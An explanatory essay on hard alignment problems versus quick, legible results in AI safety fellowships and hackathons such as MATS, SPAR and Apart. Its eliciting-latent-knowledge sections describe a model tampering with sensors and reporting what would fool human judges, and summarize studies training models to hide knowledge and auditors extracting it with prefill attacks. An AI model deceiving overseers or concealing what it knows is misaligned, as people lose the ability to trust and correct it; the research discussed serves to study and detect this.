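# Hard Alignment Problems and Quick, Legible Results in AI Safety Research Programs

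## Hard problems, legible results and how the short programs work

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it studies today's systems, but some looks ahead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers who study superintelligence often identify *central problems*, or "hard parts", that somebody must solve before a superintelligent AI could be safe and that nobody yet knows how to solve. They disagree about which problems qualify.

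The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, and the researcher John Wentworth tell newcomers to work directly on the central problems. But most newcomers now arrive through short programs (weekend hackathons, part-time mentorships and fellowships of up to about three months). At the end, someone judges what the newcomer made, which is easiest when there is a *legible output*, such as a paper, a demo or a benchmark, whose quality an outsider can judge quickly. People have long argued about whether someone on that schedule can also work on a central problem.

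### An example: eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which it called "an open problem which we believe is central to alignment". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the report's set-up, in which a company trains a model to predict what its cameras and other sensors will show, then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these plans look good because they go well, but others involve tampering with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really going on. The model "knows" about the tampering in the loose sense that the information is somewhere in its internal computation and shapes its predictions. The problem is how to train the model to report what it knows.

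The obvious remedy is to ask the model questions and train it on answers that people have checked. Two very different ways of answering would pass that training. A *direct translator* reports what the model internally represents. A *human simulator* reports what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence. Their answers are identical wherever people can tell what happened, so the checked examples cannot distinguish them. The answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool the judge, who then cannot supply a correct answer to train on. A popular account, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, likens the outcome to a coin flip. The odds of getting a direct translator may be worse, because imitating a human judge could take far less computation than translating everything the model represents into human terms.

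ARC works on this through a kind of game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other, the "breaker", describes a way the world could be in which the strategy fails. By early 2022, according to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the breaker had beaten every strategy ARC had thought of. The breaker may assume, for instance, that the model's concepts differ so much from human ones that any translation is enormously complex, or that no further test after the tampering would reveal anything wrong. ARC granted that such situations "may or may not come up in practice", but wanted a strategy that worked even then.

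ARC's ELK contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an especially promising new idea. An entrant could win a smaller prize without solving ELK by proposing a strategy that handled all the known counterexamples, so that the breaker needed a new one.

A newcomer who spends three months on ELK will probably end up with a handful of strategies, a counterexample to each, and a much better grasp of why the problem is hard. That can be real progress. ARC described the main contribution of its own report in nearly those terms, as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of the difficulty. But a hiring manager who has not followed the work cannot easily tell a deep counterexample from a shallow one. The contest does show that partial progress on ELK can be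 graded within weeks if the people who posed the problem do the grading.

Researchers have made progress on a narrower question about current models, which is whether they can recover knowledge that a model hides. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never states it. They recovered the word both from the model's text alone and by mechanistic interpretability, which examines the model's internal workings. In a larger follow-up five months later, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing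 the user's gender. Prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, worked best. The team released the models and code as a public benchmark.

These are good legible outputs because they report how often an auditor guesses a model's secret. The researchers could count this because they planted the secret themselves and it was something people already have a word for. ARC's hard cases have neither property. Cywiński and colleagues call the Taboo model a "proof-of-concept setting" and the work a step towards the larger problem, which seems fair. It is still unknown whether the methods would work on knowledge that humans have no concepts for.

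Some versions of the problem fall in between. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) keeps the tampered sensors but relies on having several measurements, or one rich one like a video, since failed attempts at tampering might leave traces in them. It suggests this is probably much easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, but calls that view "quite speculative". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the direct translator and the human simulator. It proposes training a model under many stated levels of oversight, in the hope that at deployment the model will behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. Other versions are small enough for a weekend. At a hackathon with 34 participants, Apart Research gave a prize to a project on how well one method for finding latent knowledge generalizes.

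### Legible problems are something else

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai uses "legible" differently, to describe the problems themselves. Company leaders and government policymakers understand a *legible problem* well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. An *illegible problem* is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI, or allow others to, before the problem is solved. Dai adds that problems fall on a spectrum between the two.

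Suppose a company must solve two problems to build a safe superintelligence, and its leaders understand only one of them. They wait to deploy until that legible problem is solved, which gives researchers time to work on the other. If the legible problem is solved first, the company deploys with the illegible one still open. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe because, like work that makes AI more capable, it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for illegible problems. Work on illegible problems does not have this effect. Dai thinks it is best to make an illegible problem legible, since decision makers are unlikely to include a solution in the AI they deploy if they cannot see the problem it solves.

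The argument depends heavily on leaders actually holding back AI releases while legible problems remain unsolved. One commenter called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because unsolved alignment problems are in plain view and the Pentagon still announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If nobody is waiting for the legible problems to be solved, solving them does not bring release any closer. A contract for a present-day chatbot is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a superintelligence, but Dai's post does not give a case in which an open problem held back a release.

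Dai also reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the now standard method of training models on people's ratings. Christiano's argument is that solving a legible problem, such as aligning current models, may be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one, such as aligning much stronger models. Dai responds by asking whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

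A central problem can be legible or illegible in Dai's sense, and ELK is arguably both. The story of the tampered camera is easy to explain to a minister, and a company that caught its model lying about its sensors would find that hard to ignore. But a good human simulator would pass every check the company knew how to run, so its leaders would believe the problem was solved, and Dai's distinction depends on how things look to them given the information they have.

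A commenter on the post suggested philosophical problems as clearer examples of illegible problems, and cited a philosopher's remark that AI researchers have little interest in them. The reply was that most of these problems could wait until after advanced AI arrives, if that AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. On that view, they are illegible but not central.

So a legible output can help with an illegible problem. If a fellow spends ten weeks on a demo that makes policymakers see a danger they had missed, the fellow has done what Dai recommends most and has also produced a concrete result.

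### MATS

MATS is a nonprofit that now runs three fellowships a year. It had trained 446 fellows over four years when it advertised its Summer 2026 program. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes the latest fellowship, which ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from September 28 to December 4. MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The summer program lasted twelve weeks and offered a stipend of $15,000 in total.

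Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Governance. Those who advance then apply to streams, each with one or more mentors and a research agenda. Depending on the stream, applicants may have interviews, take coding tests or submit writing samples.

Who picks the project also depends on the stream. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and assignments follow in the second week. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose nearly anything within the field, subject to agreement. ARC also has a stream, on a mathematical approach to explaining how neural networks behave. There, mentor and fellow choose a project together in light of ARC's research goals.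 A newcomer who knows enough mathematics can therefore do fairly theoretical work inside MATS.

MATS does not list a finished paper among its requirements. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a closing symposium. They can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied, so many projects get much more than ten weeks. In the Anthropic stream, fellows frequently get further funding and mentorship to finish their project, usually as a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. But the extension is for fellows who have shown strong research potential during the main program, and it typically begins about two weeks after the program ends, so they have to show it early.

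### SPAR

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time. For its Spring 2026 round, which ran from February 16 to May 16, it advertised more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and MIRI, among others. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 260 hours over three months, compared with about 400 for a MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week. In 2025 SPAR paid neither mentors nor mentees. For the Spring 2026 round, it offered projects grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing (*Apps now open for Spring 2026*).

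Mentors propose the projects and choose their mentees. Some projects are much more competitive than others. In Fall 2025, one drew 249 applications and another drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% found a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

A SPAR project needs a clear account of how it would reduce catastrophic risk and must fit into three months of part-time work. The mentor therefore decides how big the question is before any mentee sees it. SPAR requires regular written reports. Its 2025 site, *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*, explained that the midterm and final reports were mandatory so that mentors and mentees would have "legible outputs from the project".

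The round closes with a virtual Demo Day, where mentees present posters and short talks. The December 2025 event had more than 90 projects and a career fair, where SPAR expected organizations such as MATS and METR, which evaluates AI models. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* tells prospective mentees that most projects result in papers. Many pairs keep working together after the three months.

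### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research sets a much shorter deadline with its weekend hackathons, which anyone can join online or at a local site. By November 2025 it had run 45 of them, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports. Teams in its 2026 hackathon for the Global South had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report on AI safety or governance, and the event received 216 submissions. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the local organizer's account, reports that 33 people came to the Bogotá site and 25 submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research before.

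Participants receive no stipend but can win prizes, which typically total a few thousand dollars per event. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes a panel of more than 40 judges for the April 2026 event, who score each entry on novelty, impact, rigor and clarity of presentation. Teams choose their own project within the event's tracks. At the *AI Manipulation Hackathon* in January 2026, suggested projects included benchmarks, detection tools and prototypes of countermeasures, though an open track also invited "novel theoretical frameworks".

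A promising entry can lead to longer work in stages. The team first has about two weeks to turn its submission into a polished blog post. If Apart accepts the post, the team enters the Studio and spends around four weeks on a formal research proposal, according to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. The best proposals may earn an invitation to a fellowship of four to six months, during which a project can become a conference paper. Some events also offer other routes. *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* offered its top teams a fast track to an interview for a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance researchers.

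Apart Research describes its program as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", and selects on research outputs at every stage. By November 2025, 105 people had been fellows, with 22 peer-reviewed publications between them. Its *Blogpost Studio Application* encourages teams to add samples, better plots and an analysis of uncertainty, and warns that those who try to improve the method itself are likely to take on more than they can finish in the time available.

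## The argument for working on the central problems directly

In 2022 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, went through about a dozen plans for making advanced AI go well and argued that nearly all of them failed to address the same problem. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment will not, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, and they did until people knew enough to invent birth control.

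The hard problem is how to point a very capable AI at any one goal its developers choose, even one that isn't good, so that it stays pointed there after the sharp left turn. Soares would count it as an enormous advance if someone could build an AI that predictably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to aim a powerful AI even at that goal, though diamond is easy to define.

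One of the plans Soares rejects uses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Developers train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the AI knows. When the AI first starts to consider deceiving people, the reporter reveals this and developers correct it with further training. After the sharp left turn, however, the AI may be gaining ability from knowledge it has built up itself, much as humans gained theirs from culture rather than genes, so more training may not fix it quickly. The AI may also think in concepts that the reporter cannot interpret, just as someone who had learned to read the visual cortex of early mammals would struggle to read the thoughts of a human doing topology. If the reporter does keep up, it has become a powerful mind too, and developers need a way to keep it honest.

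A commenter writing as one of ELK's developers replied that the developers never meant to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know. Soares had written up most of the plans as imaginary dialogues and admitted that the dialogues might misrepresent people. Another commenter objected to criticizing published research this way.

Soares gives credit to Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which looks for concepts that very different minds would all end up using, because success would solve a big part of the problem. Soares expects the research to fail, but doesn't require a plan to be likely to work. With a hundred fairly independent bets like this one, Soares would start to think the odds were good.

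Wentworth's own advice, also from 2022, is to tackle the "Hamming problems". The name comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Wentworth's examples are understanding agency in general and understanding what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth also lists three ways in which researchers avoid such problems, starting with the most common:

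- They leave the hard parts to a future AI and try to align that AI without understanding them.
- They argue that there is no time to solve the hard parts.
- They go into field-building in the hope that someone else will solve them.

Wentworth thinks trying weak ideas is useful mainly because it shows which obstacle keeps stopping them. Once the obstacle is known, a workaround can take several years and leave the field no closer to a solution when it fails.

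Some work on the central problems may be small enough for a newcomer to finish. One of Wentworth's examples was small enough to critique in a comment thread. The project was to find out whether neural networks with fairly separate modules also sit on *broad peaks*, where many nearby parameter settings perform about equally well. The intuition was that the inside of a module can be rearranged in many ways without changing its output. A commenter pointed out that this is also true of a network with only one module, so the intuition did not yet explain why having several should help.

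Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, warns that people who work on these problems can expect less funding and mentorship, and fewer research posts and collaborators, because outsiders find the important problems hard to follow. Benson-Tilsen suggests doing some more legible work on the side, and thinks it is healthier to decline to work on the core problems at all than to work on something related and pretend that it addresses them.

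Benson-Tilsen recommends that beginners play ARC's game of proposing and breaking, but with complete designs for a safe and useful AI. People who work only on components may not notice that the difficulty has moved into another component. Beginners would break five proposals, then perhaps invent one or two and break those as well. The essay draws on about a decade of attempts at the problem, but Benson-Tilsen wrote it quickly and warns that it offers no evidence.

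Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI will not be safe unless people have solved certain problems.
2. Neither easier research nor future AI will solve them along the way.
3. One more researcher therefore does the most good by working on them now.

### Does safety depend on particular problems?

Soares's problem is central only if the sharp left turn happens. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers in the imaginary dialogues, replied that it probably won't happen and that he was trying to solve alignment in the situations he did expect. Richard Ngo, another of those researchers, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

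Some commenters objected to the comparison with evolution, though neither they nor its defenders had a test that would settle the dispute. They said that AI developers choose their training data, whereas evolution involved no such choice. They also argued that human behavior has generalized rather well beyond our ancestors' environment, since people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food. Defenders of the comparison replied that evolution had already tuned the brain's reward system to produce people who do these things, and that AI developers would have to find an equivalent.

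There may also be ways to be safe without solving the hardest problem, at least for a while. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three abilities that matter: developing more capable AI safely, judging how risky a development is, and holding back when necessary. A world that was very good at holding back could go a long time without solving alignment. Soares agrees that good enough global coordination would count as winning, but in 2022 he thought the world was nowhere near it.

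Wentworth's answer is to work on problems that block many different plans, so that it matters less which plan turns out to be right. When a commenter suggested looking for the hardest necessary steps in each route to safety, Wentworth replied that those were exactly the Hamming problems.

That's a good reply as long as people can tell which steps those are. But Soares lists the ELK plan among those that miss the hard part, while Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) uses ELK as its main example of a hard problem that newcomers flinch away from. Some hard problem probably stands between today's methods and a safe superintelligence, but a newcomer who takes the advice still has to decide whose hard problem to work on.

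### Could easier research, or AI itself, get there?

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, answered Wentworth with a comparison from the history of AI. Some language researchers used to insist that neural networks only matched patterns and made no progress on real understanding. Gao thinks this belief was reasonable, and that most papers at the big machine-learning conferences are useless for building general AI. But scaling up neural networks worked, and more direct approaches to general intelligence did no better. Hardly anyone noticed the most important steps, such as the paper on scaling laws, when they came out. Early progress on a hard problem may therefore not look like work on that problem.

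Wentworth accepted this up to a point, and proposed asking whether the work will still be relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem and AI has changed in ways nobody can yet predict. Interpretability mostly passes this test, and Wentworth said that with about ten times as much time, the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. Gao then named four other promising areas, including deliberately building small examples of misaligned models and finding ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning an AI much smarter than people, though perhaps good political propaganda. One commenter, who shared Wentworth's worries about alignment, complained that critics of prosaic work keep repeating this general objection without connecting it to the details of the research. The complaint seems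 fair, because researchers can't do much with a verdict unless it comes with an argument about their particular method.

Benson-Tilsen also compares alignment researchers to people with ancient Greek technology who want to reach the moon. Most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to telescopes. Agent foundations, the theoretical research on agents and goals associated with MIRI, is like mathematicians playing around, which leads to calculus, but only after a very long time. As far as Benson-Tilsen knows, nobody has thought of an approach that would get there soon enough. This is a much weaker case for agent foundations than its critics might expect.

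Researchers also disagree about method. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, recommended finding the hardest difficulties that researchers can describe concretely and solving those, expecting to learn general lessons while doing so. Wentworth objected that this assumes away the cases where describing the problem properly is the hard part. Christiano answered that a concrete description didn't have to be formal, and that examples of the difficulty and of how it defeats particular approaches were enough. He didn't yet have such examples for the sharp left turn.

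Many researchers in prosaic alignment, the study of current AI systems and their likely successors, want to align an AI that is good enough to do alignment research and then hand it the remaining problems. Aligning such an AI is a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence, because people may still be able to check the work of an AI near their own level.

Soares thinks that an AI able to make sense of an alien mind may already have gone through the sharp left turn. People would then need the solution before they could trust the AI looking for it. A commenter thought this was too pessimistic, because people can build pretty useful AI without getting near that point. AI has since become far more useful, and it can now do some research that people had tried and failed to do. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that solved a very well-known open Erdős problem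 in mathematics.

Mathematicians can check a proof, but a plan for aligning a superintelligence could look right to every judge and still be wrong, as a human simulator's answers could. High scores on alignment tasks that people already know how to grade would not remove this worry.

No one has solved the problem by other means either. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI. This is stronger evidence against optimism than against the plan to hand the problem over, because someone with that plan would not expect the company to have a solution yet.

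### Is this where one more researcher helps most?

Even if the central problems are real and only direct work will solve them, the value of one person's work on them still depends on how much a solution matters, how few others are trying, and how likely that person is to make progress.

Advocates make a good point about how few people work on the central problems. In 2022 Soares counted three to six people doing the kind of foundational research that MIRI supported, and thought that if there were fifty, one of them might find an idea that leads to a solution of the whole problem. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The commenter argued that this is far too little effort to show that the problem is beyond us. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because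 they shared a wrong idea about absolute rest, until Einstein rather suddenly did away with that idea.

The argument is weaker on the chance of making progress. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". A very important problem can still be a poor choice for somebody who has no idea where to start.

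Wentworth replies that some people do know where to start. Physicists in particular tend to see ways to start once they understand the hard parts, and the work takes roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", with or without the degree. Wentworth has tried to train others and found no substitute for years of technical study. On this view, the argument applies more or less only to a small group. Benson-Tilsen tells readers, "You may not be cut out for this research", and adds that this is fine. Soares says he tried to solve the problem for a few years and failed.

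A second reviewer liked the postmortem better but doubted that people should aim at "solving alignment". The reviewer wrote that researchers can do great work by following well-developed curiosity and taste, and that the field might do better to seek a deep scientific understanding than to attack one big problem. Many discoveries do happen that way. Benson-Tilsen answers that ordinary science is great but too slow.

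Some who disagreed with Soares in 2022 now think there may be very little time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If so, research driven by curiosity may not pay off in time, but foundational research may not either, since Soares expected in 2022 that research directions like MIRI's would take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

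### MIRI now wants to stop AI development first

MIRI's leaders judged their main research push largely a failure in 2020. In the autumn of 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general ability. MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

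According to a footnote, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky held the stronger view that people are not yet intelligent enough to be trying to solve technical alignment. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. In another footnote, she argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do more empirical work to support regulation.

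By May 2024, MIRI had a blunter goal, which was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). As a lesser step, it asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" so that they could stop development later if they decided to. In its current description of itself, MIRI calls stopping AI development "the only reasonable response" until someone has solved the alignment problem.

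The research has shrunk accordingly. MIRI (2025) says that it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and that it still supports "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that now includes most of its governance work.

After MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a commenter asked why, if a pause is meant to give people time for something, MIRI didn't fund research on the problems they need to solve. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some. MIRI's position is at least consistent. It still thinks that people must solve alignment before they build a superintelligence, and that the field is not on track to do so. It has given up on solving alignment through research alone in the time available, and wants more time first.

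Benson-Tilsen's priorities are much the same. Benson-Tilsen says in the advice essay that stopping AI capabilities research matters more than alignment research, and that amplifying human intelligence is also a better investment. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen adds that really good work on making AI's risks legible to others is arguably worth significantly more, at the margin, than alignment research, because it helps slow AI down. By that reasoning, a demo that alarms a minister can be worth more than a theorem about agency, even to someone who thinks the theorem is closer to the real problem.

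MIRI has also changed what it offers newcomers. Its technical governance team has been mentoring junior researchers through outside programs, and planned to do more of this in 2026 with people who might contribute to its own agenda. That agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, covers how to build the off switch and how countries could agree on a halt.

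## How short programs can select for easy problems

Wentworth thinks short programs and short grants have helped push the whole field towards easy problems. In his December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he assumes that most AI safety researchers are streetlighting and offers two explanations.

First, short programs can affect who keeps working on alignment. Two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, join MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge find the right answer. By the end, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard. She correctly realizes that she isn't making progress on it and switches to technical governance. Bob has some small results, so he continues his research and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made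 no progress on any problem that humanity's survival is likely to depend on. But such progress is very hard to measure, while anyone can see that Bob has produced something.

If enough newcomers follow the same path as Alice and Bob, most of the field ends up working on easy problems without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Wentworth concedes that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The story therefore undermines the idea that a topic must be important because many researchers work on it, but it doesn't show that the field has the wrong priorities.

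By Wentworth's account, Alice is right to leave. A more patient funder would only have paid for more months without progress. The harm comes from losing people who would have made progress with another year or two, and Wentworth doesn't estimate how many such people there are.

He thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. The head of a company wants to win the race to build general AI but also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Another holds a view that could justify racing if interpreted loosely, and the company adopts that view as policy. Even a reviewer who gave the postmortem a negative score agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

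### An invented example

To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that 50 of 100 fellows choose hard problems and 50 choose easier ones. After three months, 10% of the fellows on hard problems have some visible output, compared with 70% of the others. Funders ignore the topic and renew 90% of the fellows who have output and 20% of those who don't.

A fellow on a hard problem then has a 27% chance of renewal (10% × 90% plus 90% × 20%). A fellow on an easier problem has a 69% chance (70% × 90% plus 30% × 20%). If the same odds apply again in the next round, the numbers look like this:

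| | On hard problems | On easier problems | Share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 13.5 | 34.5 | 28% |
| After two rounds | 3.6 | 23.8 | 13% |

Nobody has changed their mind about what matters, and no funder has anything against hard problems.

The share of fellows on hard problems declines because they produce visible output less often than other fellows and funders care a lot about visible output. If either of these stopped being true, the decline would stop. Funders could reduce the difference in output by asking people who know the hard problems to judge partial progress, as ARC did in its ELK contest. If that gave 40% of the fellows on hard problems something to show, their share would be 41% after one round and 33% after two.

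The example also follows a single group with no new arrivals. If 100 new fellows joined every round, half of them on hard problems, the share of all fellows working on hard problems would settle at about 30%. The example assumes, too, that a fellow who had no results in one round is no more likely to have some in the next, which understates the chances of work that produces results late.

MATS is much more generous with extensions than these imaginary funders. Suppose all 100 fellows applied for one, and MATS accepted everyone with output and two thirds of the rest, which matches its recent rate of about 80%. The share of fellows working on hard problems would fall only from 50% to 44%. If selection at MATS is strong, most of it probably happens at other stages, such as when MATS chooses fellows and mentors or when employers hire.

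The arithmetic would be the same if the 50 fellows were working on hopeless problems instead of hard ones, and in that case the funders would be doing their job well.

### Flinching away

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers often drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. Carol, in his second story, also starts on ELK. She notices that when sensor tampering hides a failure completely, nobody can find it, fix it and try again. She briefly wonders whether ELK could be solved without relying on accurate feedback from the sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

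Any reasons Carol gives for working on an easier problem come after she has chosen it. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and say the problem can't be solved without it. She may say that an easier version is still useful, or that her work will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He expects that anyone argued out of one of these reasons will quickly find another.

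It's hard to see how Carol could prove Wentworth wrong. Two of her reasons are positions that serious researchers hold after long argument, and someone who had thought them through would say much the same things as someone who had flinched. Wentworth admits that he is guessing at what other people are thinking and that they'll find it unfair. His one piece of outside evidence is a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. Participants apparently kept inventing assumptions and insisting that the level was impossible without them. The workshop shows that people do this with puzzles, but not that alignment researchers do it in their work.

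In the comments, one skeptic asked whether the flinch happens, since researchers gain respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another commenter was sure it does, and wrote that five years earlier people had said more or less openly that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. The skeptic agreed that people sometimes choose a problem because it's tractable, but saw nothing dishonest in that. Someone who can't make progress on ELK and says so hasn't flinched in Wentworth's sense, even if they end up doing the same work as Carol.

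Wentworth blames the field's main source of newcomers, which he takes to be university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These clubs mostly bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. His remedy is to recruit people with a physicist's skills instead and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that they encourage each other's work on the hard problems. He sees the beginnings of such a community in ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment.

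The reviewer who gave the negative score said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and that his solutions were misguided. The reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. One of ILIAD's organizers was flattered by the praise but uneasy about being drawn into a "culture war". The organizer also thought that scary demos probably influence policy far more than deep science.

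Better recruits might flinch less from hard problems, but they would still face selection. A physicist who needs two years to make progress on agency will have as little to show after ten weeks as Alice did. Wentworth answers that many people at ILIAD were already making progress, so funders weren't weeding them out.

### Have MATS fellows got worse?

MATS is the best place to test some of this, because its staff and critics have argued in public about whom it admits. The main exchange took place in November 2025 under *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), a post by Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders. Kidd argued that the field should grow much faster. He said he didn't really understand the worry about diluting its quality, since programs such as MATS could simply keep their standards high.

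Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, replied that standards are not so easy to maintain. When a program becomes desirable, he argued, people who want a place for other reasons learn to look like the people its organizers want, which makes every test less informative. Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought it was obvious that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of the program half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

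Kidd disagreed, judging from the fellows he knew. He pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). He also said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores had consistently risen.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence. Habryka noted that his theory predicts more people trying to get in, and that a rising rate would have counted against it. When another commenter made a similar objection, Kidd said he hadn't meant the figure as evidence on its own.

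Habryka took the mentor ratings more seriously, but suspected they had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". MATS had become better at finding what it calls Iterators, who develop research agendas through experiments. The share of Connectors, who define new agendas, seemed to have fallen, though Kidd thought their number had generally grown along with the program. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy many times, but fellows preferred the seminars.

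Kidd and Habryka agree that a typical fellow now spends more time on experiments and less on the arguments about AI risk. They disagree about whether that's a loss, and much of the disagreement is about what the field lacks. In a related discussion, one commenter argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs skilled people to run experiments. Another replied that nobody has an idea likely to solve alignment, so good ideas must be scarce. Someone who thinks the central problems need new concepts will side with Habryka here.

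Simon Lermen, a fellow in 2023 and 2025, thought that the quality of fellows had declined slightly. He remembered more people who impressed him a lot in the earlier cohort, but also more who were very incompetent. Some fellows in 2025 had apparently never thought seriously about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and in a poll he ran, a significant minority had pre-ordered the new book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. One person's memory of two cohorts is weak evidence, but it fits another commenter's suggestion that the early cohorts were more uneven. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, a program could raise the average quality of its fellows and still produce less of that work.

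A decline could also have a more innocent explanation. The first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and were glad of a chance to work on it for a summer. Once those people had been through the program, MATS had to admit more newcomers to fill later, larger cohorts. Fellows would then know less on average about the arguments for AI risk, even if nobody gamed the application and MATS chose as well as ever. Better tests would help against gaming, but teaching would do more for newcomers who haven't read much yet.

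Later figures fit badly with Kidd's claim about ratings. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unsigned analysis of the program's internal data, posted on a standalone website and dated May 10, 2026. It found that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, from summer 2024 to winter 2026. These flat ratings support neither a steady improvement over that period nor the steady decline that Habryka described, though ratings may have risen before summer 2024, and mentors may expect more of each new cohort.

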